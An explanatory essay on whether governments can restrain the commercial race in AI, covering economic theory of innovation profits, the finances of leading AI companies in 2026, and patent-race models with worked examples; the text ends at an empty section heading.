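# Can the state restrain the race for profits from new technologies?

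## What would it mean for a state to restrain a technology race?

A technology race is a competition to develop something new in which much of the reward comes from arriving before rivals. Drug companies race for patents, and states have raced for weapons. The best-known race of 2026 is in artificial intelligence (AI), where American and Chinese companies are building ever more capable systems in the hope of very large profits. Critics often complain that competitors in such races go faster and take less care than any of them would choose if they all acted together. If this is right, someone has to restrain them, and the usual candidate is the state.

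### Where the profit comes from

In a settled market with many sellers of the same good, competition pushes the price down to the cost of making it. Economists include in that cost a normal return on capital, which is roughly what the owners could have earned by investing elsewhere at similar risk. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, gives the textbook result that such firms make "zero economic profit" in the long run. Super-profit is profit well above the normal return. A firm earns it because it has something its rivals lack, such as a patent or a machine that halves its costs.

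Marx's example in *Capital Volume One* still explains the mechanism well. Suppose every workshop in a trade makes 12 articles a day, worth a shilling (twelve pence) each. One owner finds a way to make 24 in the same day, which lowers the value of each to ninepence, as Marx calculates it from materials and labour. To sell twice as many, the owner cuts the price to tenpence, which undercuts the other workshops but is still a penny more than each article's value. The owner gains this extra penny only until competition forces the other workshops to adopt the method. In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, Marx called the gain of whoever produces under the most favourable conditions surplus-profit, and set monopoly profits aside as a separate matter.

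Lenin used "superprofits" in a different sense. In a 1920 preface to *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, he used it for the profits that capitalists in rich countries draw from abroad, on top of what they make from workers at home. This colonial sense is not part of the modern argument about technology.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described a temporary gain much like the one Marx described, and approved of it. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he called such profits "the prizes offered by capitalist society to the successful innovator". Kurz (2012) explains in *Schumpeter's New Combinations* that an innovator who brings a new product to market has no competition for a while. Then imitators enter, the price falls towards cost, and firms that had changed nothing start to lose money and have to modernise or close. By the end, the special profit has gone and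 the public has better or cheaper goods. Schumpeter argued that hardly anyone would introduce a new method if rivals could copy it perfectly from the first day, which is still a good reason to hesitate before taxing such profits away.

As Kurz reads them, Marx thought capitalists innovate because a rival who gets ahead may ruin them, whereas Schumpeter thought unusually energetic individuals innovate first and others imitate them for fear of ruin. This difference matters for slowing a race, because a tax on the winner's profit reduces the reward for winning, but a firm that innovates for fear of ruin may continue anyway.

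### Why anyone would want a rule against their own choices

The reason usually given for restraining a business is an externality, an effect on other people that the price of its product leaves out; profit alone is not a reason. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the standard example of pollution. A factory owner weighs production costs against profit but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory makes more than it would if the owner had to pay them.

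The same article points out that research also has positive externalities. A company's discoveries add to a stock of knowledge that others use without paying, so private firms tend to do too little research. Because a technology race has both harmful and beneficial spillovers, economics has no general theorem that races go too fast. Anyone who wants to restrain one has to show that the harm from haste outweighs the benefit of earlier knowledge in that case.

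Ice hockey is the everyday example of how competitors can end up in a situation none of them likes. In the 1950s and 1960s, players skated without helmets and were often badly hurt. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a teaching page on game theory, cites a 1969 *Newsweek* article in which one player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said, "I don't because the other guys don't." He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. The economist Thomas Schelling made the puzzle famous in a 1978 book. According to a column in the *Taipei Times* (2005), players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots.

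A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better and looks tougher, which helps the team win. Suppose players care more about this edge than about the safety a helmet adds. One team would then rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | The other team wears helmets | The other team goes bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **We wear helmets** | Second best: even odds, fewer injuries | Worst: we are safer but at a disadvantage |
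| **We go bareheaded** | Best: we have the edge | Third: even odds, more injuries |

A hockey team does better by taking its helmets off, whatever the other team does. Both teams reason this way, so both play without helmets, although both would prefer that everyone wore them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because, as the Taipei Times column stresses, a player gains by being better than the opponent, and an advantage disappears once everybody has it.

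A player who wears a helmet while the others go without is exercising unilateral restraint, in which one competitor holds back and the rest remain free to go on. A league regulation requiring helmets is a common rule, which binds every competitor at once. The same player can sensibly refuse to wear a helmet alone and still vote for the regulation. For the same reason, the head of a company can without hypocrisy call for regulation while going at full speed.

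In hockey, the body with the power to require helmets had its own commercial reasons to delay. Team owners did not want a helmet rule, EconPort notes, because they worried that players who all looked alike would be harder to market. The National Hockey League did not require helmets until the 1979–80 season, and then only for players who entered the league from that point on. The last player without a helmet retired after the 1996–97 season.

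The example also leaves out two things that matter for technology. First, a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, while a company that rushes out a dangerous product may hurt people who have no part in the competition and no vote on its rules. Second, hockey teams belong to a league that can set rules for all of them. A government can do the same for companies on its own territory, but no comparable authority can do it for governments. A national law that is a common rule for American companies is therefore, to countries across the Pacific, unilateral restraint by the United States.

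### Four things a government might do

People use the word "restrain" for policies with different aims. If a new pesticide works well but may harm the people who spray it, a government could ban it, require long field trials before each new version goes on sale, or license only those formulations that break down quickly in the soil. It could also let the manufacturer sell the pesticide freely and tax the profits.

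Stopping a technology means that nobody develops or uses it, either permanently or for a set time. In the AI debate, "pause" usually means a temporary stop.

Slowing a race means that the same technology arrives later. In AI, the current term is pacing, which means limiting the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping development. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, for instance to test the product or prepare the people it will affect.

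Steering changes which version of a technology gets built. The helmet rule is an example, since it didn't require anyone to play less hockey. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) propose something similar for AI. They want the United States to aim for systems that are more useful, reliable and safe, whereas current policy aims mainly at being ahead.

Taking part of the profit moves money from the winners to the public. Whether it slows development depends on how much the smaller prize discourages competitors. A tax on profit differs from the tax that the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, which, as Helbling explains, would make polluters pay an amount equal to the harm they did to others. A firm can reduce that kind of tax by doing less harm, so the tax can slow or steer development. A tax on profit charges careful and reckless firms the same amount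 if they earn the same.

One law can serve several of these purposes. Compulsory trials, for example, both delay a drug and weed out its worst versions. But a law can also serve one purpose without serving another. A heavy tax on AI companies might satisfy someone who worries that a few shareholders will own everything, even if development stays rapid, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. Both people could support "reining in AI" and still disagree about what the law should do.

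### Who is racing in AI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training and running them takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A model stops being a frontier model when developers build enough more capable ones, so a law regulating the frontier needs a more stable criterion, such as an amount of compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

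At the end of 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An August 2026 survey by the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates"), adds a fourth, Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds large models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a Chinese "rotating cast of dozens". DeepSeek is the best known of these abroad, and others include Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Three companies under one government could at least meet in a room, which is harder to imagine for a group of dozens whose members change from year to year.

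Governments are also competing, and the one that would have to restrain American companies has said it wants them to win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race," and Arbel and Tokson report that its main goal is "dominance in this global race."

Arbel and Tokson doubt that "race" is the right word, because a race has a finish line and AI has none. They also argue that leads are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model out four months later. The definition of a technology race given above requires a reward for being early but not a finish line. If copies arrive within months, that reward may be smaller than the competitors suppose. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. In stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines,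 the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They add that talk of a race can help to create one, since each country takes the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own.

### The claim, taken apart

In the summer of 2026, the case for state restraint gained some unexpected supporters when leaders and employees of AI companies began calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summed up their position in the terms of the hockey example: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. The full case has four steps.

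1. The prospect of super-profit is what makes developers go so fast.
2. The competitors cannot restrain themselves, either singly or by agreement with one another.
3. The state must therefore act, and must act early.
4. When the state acts, it works: development becomes slower or safer than it would otherwise have been.

Each of these could be false while the other three are true, and the consequences would differ a good deal.

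The claim that profit drives the race would be wrong if developers were motivated mainly by something else, such as national rivalry, scientific ambition or fear of being left behind. There would still be a race, but a government that targeted profits would be addressing the wrong cause. It might do better to give competitors some assurance about what their rivals were doing.

If rivals can restrain themselves, the state could leave them to do so. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can sometimes negotiate a solution without a regulator. According to Helbling, this requires clear property rights, low costs of making a deal, and no uncertainty or hidden information. A secretive industry with an uncertain product seems unlikely to meet these conditions, but rival companies can cooperate in other ways.

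Expecting a state to act early is different from expecting it to act at all. The hockey league adopted its rule ten years after the *Newsweek* article. The delay presumably did serious harm to some players, but the league could still make a rule. With some technologies, a state that waits may be too late, either because the damage from the first serious accident can't be repaired or because the industry has grown too powerful to regulate. But a government that legislates before anyone understands the danger may restrain the wrong thing.

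A law to restrain a technology race can fail because companies evade it or move abroad. It can also fail through regulatory capture, in which the firms it should restrain shape it to their own advantage. Even a law that everybody obeys may change nothing if the technology would have developed slowly anyway. To judge that, one needs to know what would have happened without the law (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Whether a law has worked also depends on which kind of restraint the government was attempting. A tax that raises billions has worked as a tax, even if it doesn't delay the release of the next model.

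## How large are the expected profits, and who gets to keep them?

Revenue is the money a company takes from its customers. Accounting profit is what remains after costs, and super-profit is the part of that profit above a normal return. News coverage of AI often confuses the three, which makes the race look more lucrative than it has been so far. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had enormous revenue but were still making losses under standard accounting. The clearest super-profit went to a company that sells chips to AI developers.

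### What the companies earn now

Nvidia's processors handle much of the computation for training and running AI models. In the three months to 25 October 2026, the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or about two-thirds of revenue. Operating profit is what the business earns before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments. At that pace Nvidia makes $310 billion a year. If a normal return is 10 percent, an ordinary business would need $3.1 trillion of capital to earn as much. Nvidia needs only a small fraction of that because it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them.

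Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was roughly breaking even when it filed its S-1, the document American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An amended filing a week later showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power rented at short notice. The third-quarter result also included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which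 Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is misleading. The company had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Because investors expected Anthropic to become very profitable, its value rose, and so did the value of the shares it had promised. Accountants record that increase as a loss. This paper loss and similar items made up $72.4 billion of the total.

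OpenAI had not published comparable accounts, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, as EconoTimes calculated in *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) from numbers in the *Wall Street Journal*. An adjusted loss leaves out some costs, often the shares a company gives to staff. A later article, Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), puts the quarter's loss at $13.5 billion, presumably with those costs included. On either figure, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

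| Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
| Alphabet (owner of Google), all business | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit |
| Google Cloud alone | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |

Google is the one frontier developer in the table with a large profit, but half of its revenue still comes from search. The part closest to AI is Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services. Its quarterly operating profit tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Whether any of this is super-profit depends on how much capital was invested. Alphabet expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in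 2027, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). A normal return of 10 percent on those two years' spending alone would be $50 billion a year, while Google Cloud currently earns about $44 billion a year. The comparison is rough because some of the new equipment will serve search and advertising. Still, even after tripling, Google Cloud's profit may turn out to be only a normal return on the capital invested.

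Meta also pays for AI out of advertising. Its revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported that its AI business had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion and capital spending of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Part of that revenue comes from leasing computers to rivals, including Anthropic, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. That would be about half of the quarter's AI revenue.

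### What the share prices assume

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering ever, which raised $81.3 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Within hours the shares rose as high as $114.99, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to around $95 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX had gone public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and by November it was hoping for $1.4 trillion (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026).

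A company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect it to make in the future. If an investor wants 10 percent a year from a company worth $1.5 trillion, and its profits eventually level off, those profits have to reach $150 billion a year, or more if they take long to arrive. Anthropic's total revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is $68 billion a year.

If such profits arrive, people who bought at the offer price will earn only a normal return, because the price already included them. The excess will go to those who held shares earlier, mainly founders, employees and the first investors. Anthropic's seven founders say they plan to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company is putting 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).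 This would move a good part of the gain to charity, but it wouldn't reduce the gain or the company's eagerness to earn it.

### Nordhaus's two percent

History suggests that innovators keep very little of the value of their inventions. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as profit or pass it on in lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) measured this process, which Schumpeter had described, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He used data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the gain from rising productivity firms had kept.

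Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the yearly benefit from their innovations, and that this profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. That left them less than 6 cents of each dollar of yearly benefit after one year, and less than one cent after ten. The public continues to benefit from the cheaper product permanently. Adding up all the years, with distant ones counting for less, Nordhaus found that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

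The 2 percent figure is an average for a whole economy. It covers improvements that nobody owned, such as better management, as well as patented inventions whose owners kept a far larger share. Nordhaus's data also end before Google or Facebook made much money. The figure is not a forecast of what AI companies will keep, and Nvidia is currently keeping more than 2 percent.

The estimate gives AI investors reason for caution. In a later version of the paper, Nordhaus described the "alchemist fallacy," in which someone who discovers how to turn lead into gold expects to be rich, forgetting that gold will then be about as cheap as lead. Software that does a lawyer's work for a few dollars may likewise bring in a few dollars, however much lawyers used to charge. But a company that kept only 2.2 percent of the value of its products could still earn $150 billion a year if they were worth $6.8 trillion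 a year to the world, which is between 5 and 6 percent of world output. People who expect AI to do most human work would find that share of output modest.

If users receive most of the benefit of AI, they also bear most of the loss from slowing it down. But Nordhaus measured gains in productivity. His estimate that users receive 98 percent of the benefit leaves out any harm that a technology does to people who never bought it, so a race can benefit customers and still be too dangerous.

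### Could a leader keep its advantage?

Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion are betting that AI developers will keep a larger share of the gains than Nordhaus's average. One reason they might be right is that training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can spread that cost across the most people.

Compute is also scarce. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic disclosed it had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. The capacity it rents at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than the capacity it booked years ahead. A newcomer without long contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its compute, which gives established companies the kind of cost advantage that Marx's workshop owner had. Yet the scarcity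 has so far enriched the sellers of compute far more than the model developers who buy it. The scarcity may also be temporary, since according to Gerut technology companies are spending $2 trillion on new capacity in two years.

The best argument for lasting super-profit is that AI may speed up its own development. If a leading model helps to build a better successor, which helps to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. In language added to its amended filing, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic said it expected that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A rich rival can buy scale and compute but may not be able to buy this kind of lead. But the lead would grow only if rivals' models sped up their research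 less, and those rivals have very good models too.

Price cuts are the first piece of evidence against a lasting advantage. Anthropic estimated that lower prices for new models and discounts to customers reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so any price war was mild.

Customers can also leave. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from usage charges, much of it without any long-term commitment. OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows how quickly growth can stop. In October it reported annualised revenue, a projection of a full year's sales from recent ones, of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier was $20 billion higher. Blake attributes part of the gap to a change in accounting,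 but the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, after a new model had disappointed customers.

Copying may matter more than either. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by some months. Once a free model can do a task, a developer can charge little more for that task than the cost of running the computers. Developers can then earn super-profits only from what the free models can't yet do. However, Anthropic was still ahead of OpenAI in revenue five months after Axios warned, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026), that its lead "could be fleeting".

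Unless AI starts to speed up its own development, developers will most likely hold a series of short leads, each profitable while it lasts. This is closer to Marx's picture of competition than to Schumpeter's, because a company that stops improving loses its customers within a year or so. Chip suppliers can expect to do better for as long as their chips stay scarce.

### Why companies keep spending without profits

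Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, though the payments are spread over about two decades. A lease on one set of equipment comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Many of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and Franzen reports that missing some obligations could put the company in default on others.

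Debts like these make slowing down expensive. A developer that postponed its next model for a year would save little, because it would still have to pay for its data centres while competitors and free models reduced what it could charge for the old one. Alphabet has listed $1.08 trillion of commitments of its own (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and owes interest on them whether or not its next model is ready.

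Companies that lose money also have to keep persuading people to lend or invest more. OpenAI has relied on rising annualised revenue to justify its spending, and it hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027. If it voluntarily paused just before that, it would look to many buyers like a company in trouble. Established companies have begun to depend on outside money too. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, more than its operating profit, and was $9.1 billion short after paying all its bills. In June it had raised $84.8 billion by issuing shares.

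Investors can also slow the race. When Alphabet published those results, its shares fell by more than 11 percent in after-hours trading, partly because people worried about the cash. OpenAI was struggling in December to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. If investors lost faith altogether, the race might slow more abruptly than any regulator would propose. But investors would be responding to doubts about profit, so they might not stop a dangerous system that sold well.

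The companies' profits depend partly on one another. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud and is also a customer of SpaceX. Alphabet owns part of SpaceX, and an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments reduced its third-quarter earnings. The analyst Craig Moffett, cited by EconoTimes, argued that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology sector to support its expansion, because technology firms can't keep paying one another forever.

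Ordinary savers are exposed to the AI race through their pensions. At the end of 2025, seven big technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the index that many American pension funds follow. Anthropic and SpaceX, together worth more than $3 trillion, listed their shares in 2026. A government that slowed AI sharply would risk cutting the value of its voters' pensions. That gives politicians a reason to let the race continue even if the profits never come.

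### Promises to limit profit in advance

OpenAI once tried to settle who would keep its profits before it had any. It began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Later investors were to have lower caps, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit.

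The cap was so high that it can hardly have discouraged anyone, and OpenAI set off the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT in 2022 while the cap was in force. OpenAI dropped the cap when it needed more capital. In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion and reserved the right to reduce the amount sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

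The foundation may well do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, because under the old rules it would have waited until investors had reached their caps. But it would get far less than before if OpenAI became the richest company in history, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general arrangement in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for example above 1 percent of world output, and the share would rise with profits. They reasoned that signing early would have a low expected cost, because such profits are unlikely and nobody knows yet who will earn them. The promise would also earn the company goodwill.

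One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year. Nvidia, with the largest super-profit in the industry, earns about a quarter of that. A windfall clause would therefore have cost AI companies nothing so far, so it is easy for them to accept but would hardly slow them down. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it to share out very large profits, and it depends on companies volunteering, whereas a tax on super-profits could reach every firm in a country. OpenAI's experience suggests that making such a promise is easier than keeping it in force once investors with tens of billions of dollars want it removed.

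## Why do rivals develop faster than they would jointly choose?

Economists have studied races for a prize since the late 1970s, usually with patents as the example. A patent gives the first inventor the sole right to an invention for some years, so a firm that finishes a week late may get nothing. In models of such races, even firms that calculate perfectly develop faster than is good for their own profits, though in some cases rivalry hardly speeds them up.

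### The payoff from racing

Research is uncertain, so spending more on it improves a firm's chance of success by a given date but doesn't guarantee it. Economists describe that chance with a hazard, h, the rate per year at which success arrives if it has not arrived yet. A firm with a hazard of 0.27 a year waits 1/0.27 years on average, or about 3.7 years. A higher hazard costs more, and h is in effect the firm's speed.

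Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed that each firm pays for research continuously until somebody succeeds. Leaving out a fixed cost of entry, which doesn't affect the choice of speed, a firm's place in the race is worth

W = (hV − c(h)) / (r + H)

Here V is the prize, c(h) is what the firm spends per year to keep up speed h, and r is the interest rate at which it discounts future money. H is the sum of all the firms' hazards, including its own.

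The numerator is the firm's expected gain per year, which is its yearly chance of winning times the prize, minus its yearly spending. Dividing by the denominator turns this yearly gain into a total. An income of $1 a year for ever is worth $1/r today. Income from a race stops as soon as anyone succeeds, which happens at rate H, so $1 a year from a race is worth only $1/(r + H). A rival's speed enters the formula only through H. A faster rival doesn't change the firm's prize or yearly costs, but tends to end its chance of winning sooner.

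Suppose the prize is worth 1, the interest rate is 5 percent a year, and research at speed h costs h²/2 a year, so doubling the speed quadruples the yearly cost.

| | Speed of each firm | Expected wait for the discovery | Value of each firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.27 | 3.7 years | 0.73 |
| Two rivals | 0.68 | 0.73 years | 0.32 |
| Two firms that agree on a speed | 0.20 | 2.5 years | 0.40 |

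If the prize is $10 billion, each of the two rivals spends $2.3 billion a year, compared with $200 million a year under the agreement. Racing brings the prize forward by 21 months, which is worth about $0.4 billion to each firm, but it adds about $1.2 billion to each firm's expected research spending. Each firm has an even chance of winning either way.

### Where the extra speed comes from

To find a firm's best speed, take the derivative of W with respect to h and set it to zero:

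(V − c′(h))(r + H) − (hV − c(h)) = 0

Dividing by r + H gives the first-order condition, c′(h) = V − W. The left side is the cost of a little more speed. The right side is the firm's gain from succeeding, which is the prize minus the value of its place in the race, since success ends the race. In the example c′(h) = h, so the lone firm chooses 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and each rival chooses 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

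Two firms that set their speed jointly choose the one that maximises their combined value, 2W. Their condition is c′(h) = V − 2W, which gives 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The second W is the value of the other firm's place in the race, which a success also destroys. A rival ignores that loss because the other firm bears it, so the race can go too fast even if neither firm is greedy or badly informed.

The agreement is also hard to keep. If one firm holds to 0.20, the other does best by raising its speed to 0.50. With a $10 billion prize, the cheater's position is worth $5 billion instead of $4 billion, and the honest firm's falls to $2.4 billion. The honest firm then does best by raising its own speed to 0.63, and further replies bring both firms to 0.68. Each firm would vote for a limit that it wouldn't keep on its own, as in the hockey example.

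A third rival makes the firms worse off. Each chooses 0.80, the expected wait falls to five months, and the three positions together are worth less than the lone firm's position.

This last result depends on how firms pay for research. In Loury's earlier model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. Each new rival lowers the chance that the money will earn anything, so each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. The first discovery still comes earlier because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde assumed instead that firms pay as they go. A firm then stops spending when a rival succeeds, so it loses less by going fast against many rivals. AI developers pay in both ways. Anthropic's long contracts for computing power resemble Loury's payment at the start, and the capacity it rents at short notice is closer to Lee and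 Wilde's running cost.

In both models, whatever the number of rivals, each invests more than would be best for them jointly. Loury also found that too many firms may enter, since a newcomer ignores how much it reduces the other firms' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, separated competition in research from competition in selling existing products. Competition in research raised the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition between existing products lowered it.

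### Firms with something to lose

A firm that already makes money from an old product has less to gain from a new one than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns $4 billion a year, and a new product would raise that to $10 billion. The monopolist would gain $6 billion, but a newcomer would gain the full $10 billion. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect, because the monopolist partly replaces its own profits. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of this literature, explains that Arrow's monopolist faces no competition, even in developing the new product.

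If the lone firm in the worked example already has an old product that earns 40 percent as much per year as the new one would, its best speed drops from 0.27 to 0.20, and the expected wait grows from 3.7 years to five. If it also faces a challenger that has no old product and whose success would make the incumbent's worthless, the challenger chooses a speed of 0.68 and the incumbent 0.67. The replacement effect almost vanishes because the incumbent will probably soon lose its old profits anyway.

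So an established firm may develop slowly while it feels safe, then more than triple its speed when a rival appears. The prize is the same, but the firm now fears losing its existing business. Marx used this fear to explain why capitalists innovate. Google may be in this position, since AI chatbots can answer many of the questions people now type into its search engine. If Google slowed its chatbot development to protect search, it would gain little while OpenAI and Anthropic continued theirs.

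An incumbent can even have more reason to hurry than its challenger. In a model Gilbert built with David Newbery in 1982, the firm that spends most on research is certain to get the patent. If the invention improves on the old product without making it obsolete, a monopolist that wins keeps its monopoly, while a challenger that wins has to compete with the old product. The monopolist can therefore afford to outbid the challenger. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that the challenger can invest more than the monopolist when research is uncertain and the invention makes the old product obsolete. In the example above, the challenger invests very slightly more.

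### Followers who give up

The patent-race models described so far are odd in that no firm can be ahead. A firm's chance of success today depends only on what it spends today, so a firm that has worked for ten years is level with one that started this morning if both spend the same amount. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models "memoryless", since the knowledge a firm has built up makes no difference to its present research.

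*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of discovery depends on its accumulated experience. In the simplest case, the patent is valuable enough to cover the cost of one research programme but not two, and one firm starts slightly earlier. That firm will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even if its rival never quits. From then on the follower could expect only losses and would have to drop out, and because it can foresee this, it drops out at the beginning. A tiny head start is enough to cause this, even if the follower's chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

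A follower stays in the race if it has some hope of taking the lead. It can have that hope when research has several stages, because it may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. It can also have it when firms can't see each other's progress, because it may catch up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues found that under these conditions firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out once one firm is far enough ahead.

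Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar results in the 1980s. Gilbert compares the leader in such models to the leading boat in a sailing race, which doesn't need more sail as long as it can block the wind from the boats behind it. A leader whose rivals have given up can act as if it were alone, which in the example would mean 0.27 instead of 0.68.

But a firm that falls behind doesn't always cut its research spending. Doraszelski simulated races in which both past and present research raise the chance of success. A firm with a large stock of knowledge could spend less and wait for its earlier work to succeed, while the firm behind often spent more to catch up. Whether a gap between rivals slows the race therefore depends on how research works in the industry.

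The leading AI developers fit the description of firms that compete hard. They are within months of one another, a new method can put a follower in front, and outsiders often learn what a laboratory has built only when it releases a model. A developer that slowed down would probably lose a three-month lead, though it might give up little if it were two years ahead.

### When copying is easy

The loser of a race also gets something if rivals can copy the invention. If the whole prize in the example is still worth 1 but the loser gets 40 percent of it, each firm chooses a speed of 0.20, the speed the two would have agreed on. The total prize is the same as before, so the race was too fast only because the winner got so much more than the loser. A tax on the winner would instead shrink the prize and give the loser nothing.

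Copying can also slow research too much. If winner and loser share the prize equally, each firm chooses 0.11, and the expected wait is 4.4 years. Even the firms would prefer to go faster, but each hopes the other will pay for the discovery. This is Schumpeter's worry about perfect copying. The problem would be worse in practice, because copying usually also lowers the price, which shrinks the total prize.

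Copying has this effect only if it is cheap and quick. Gilbert points out that if a second firm must pay for its own research and would then face fierce price competition, it will stay out. The first inventor then has the market to itself even without a patent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI in a model that also includes a shared danger. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, copying in AI takes months, which gives the first developer enough time to win customers.

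### Too fast for the firms, too slow for the public?

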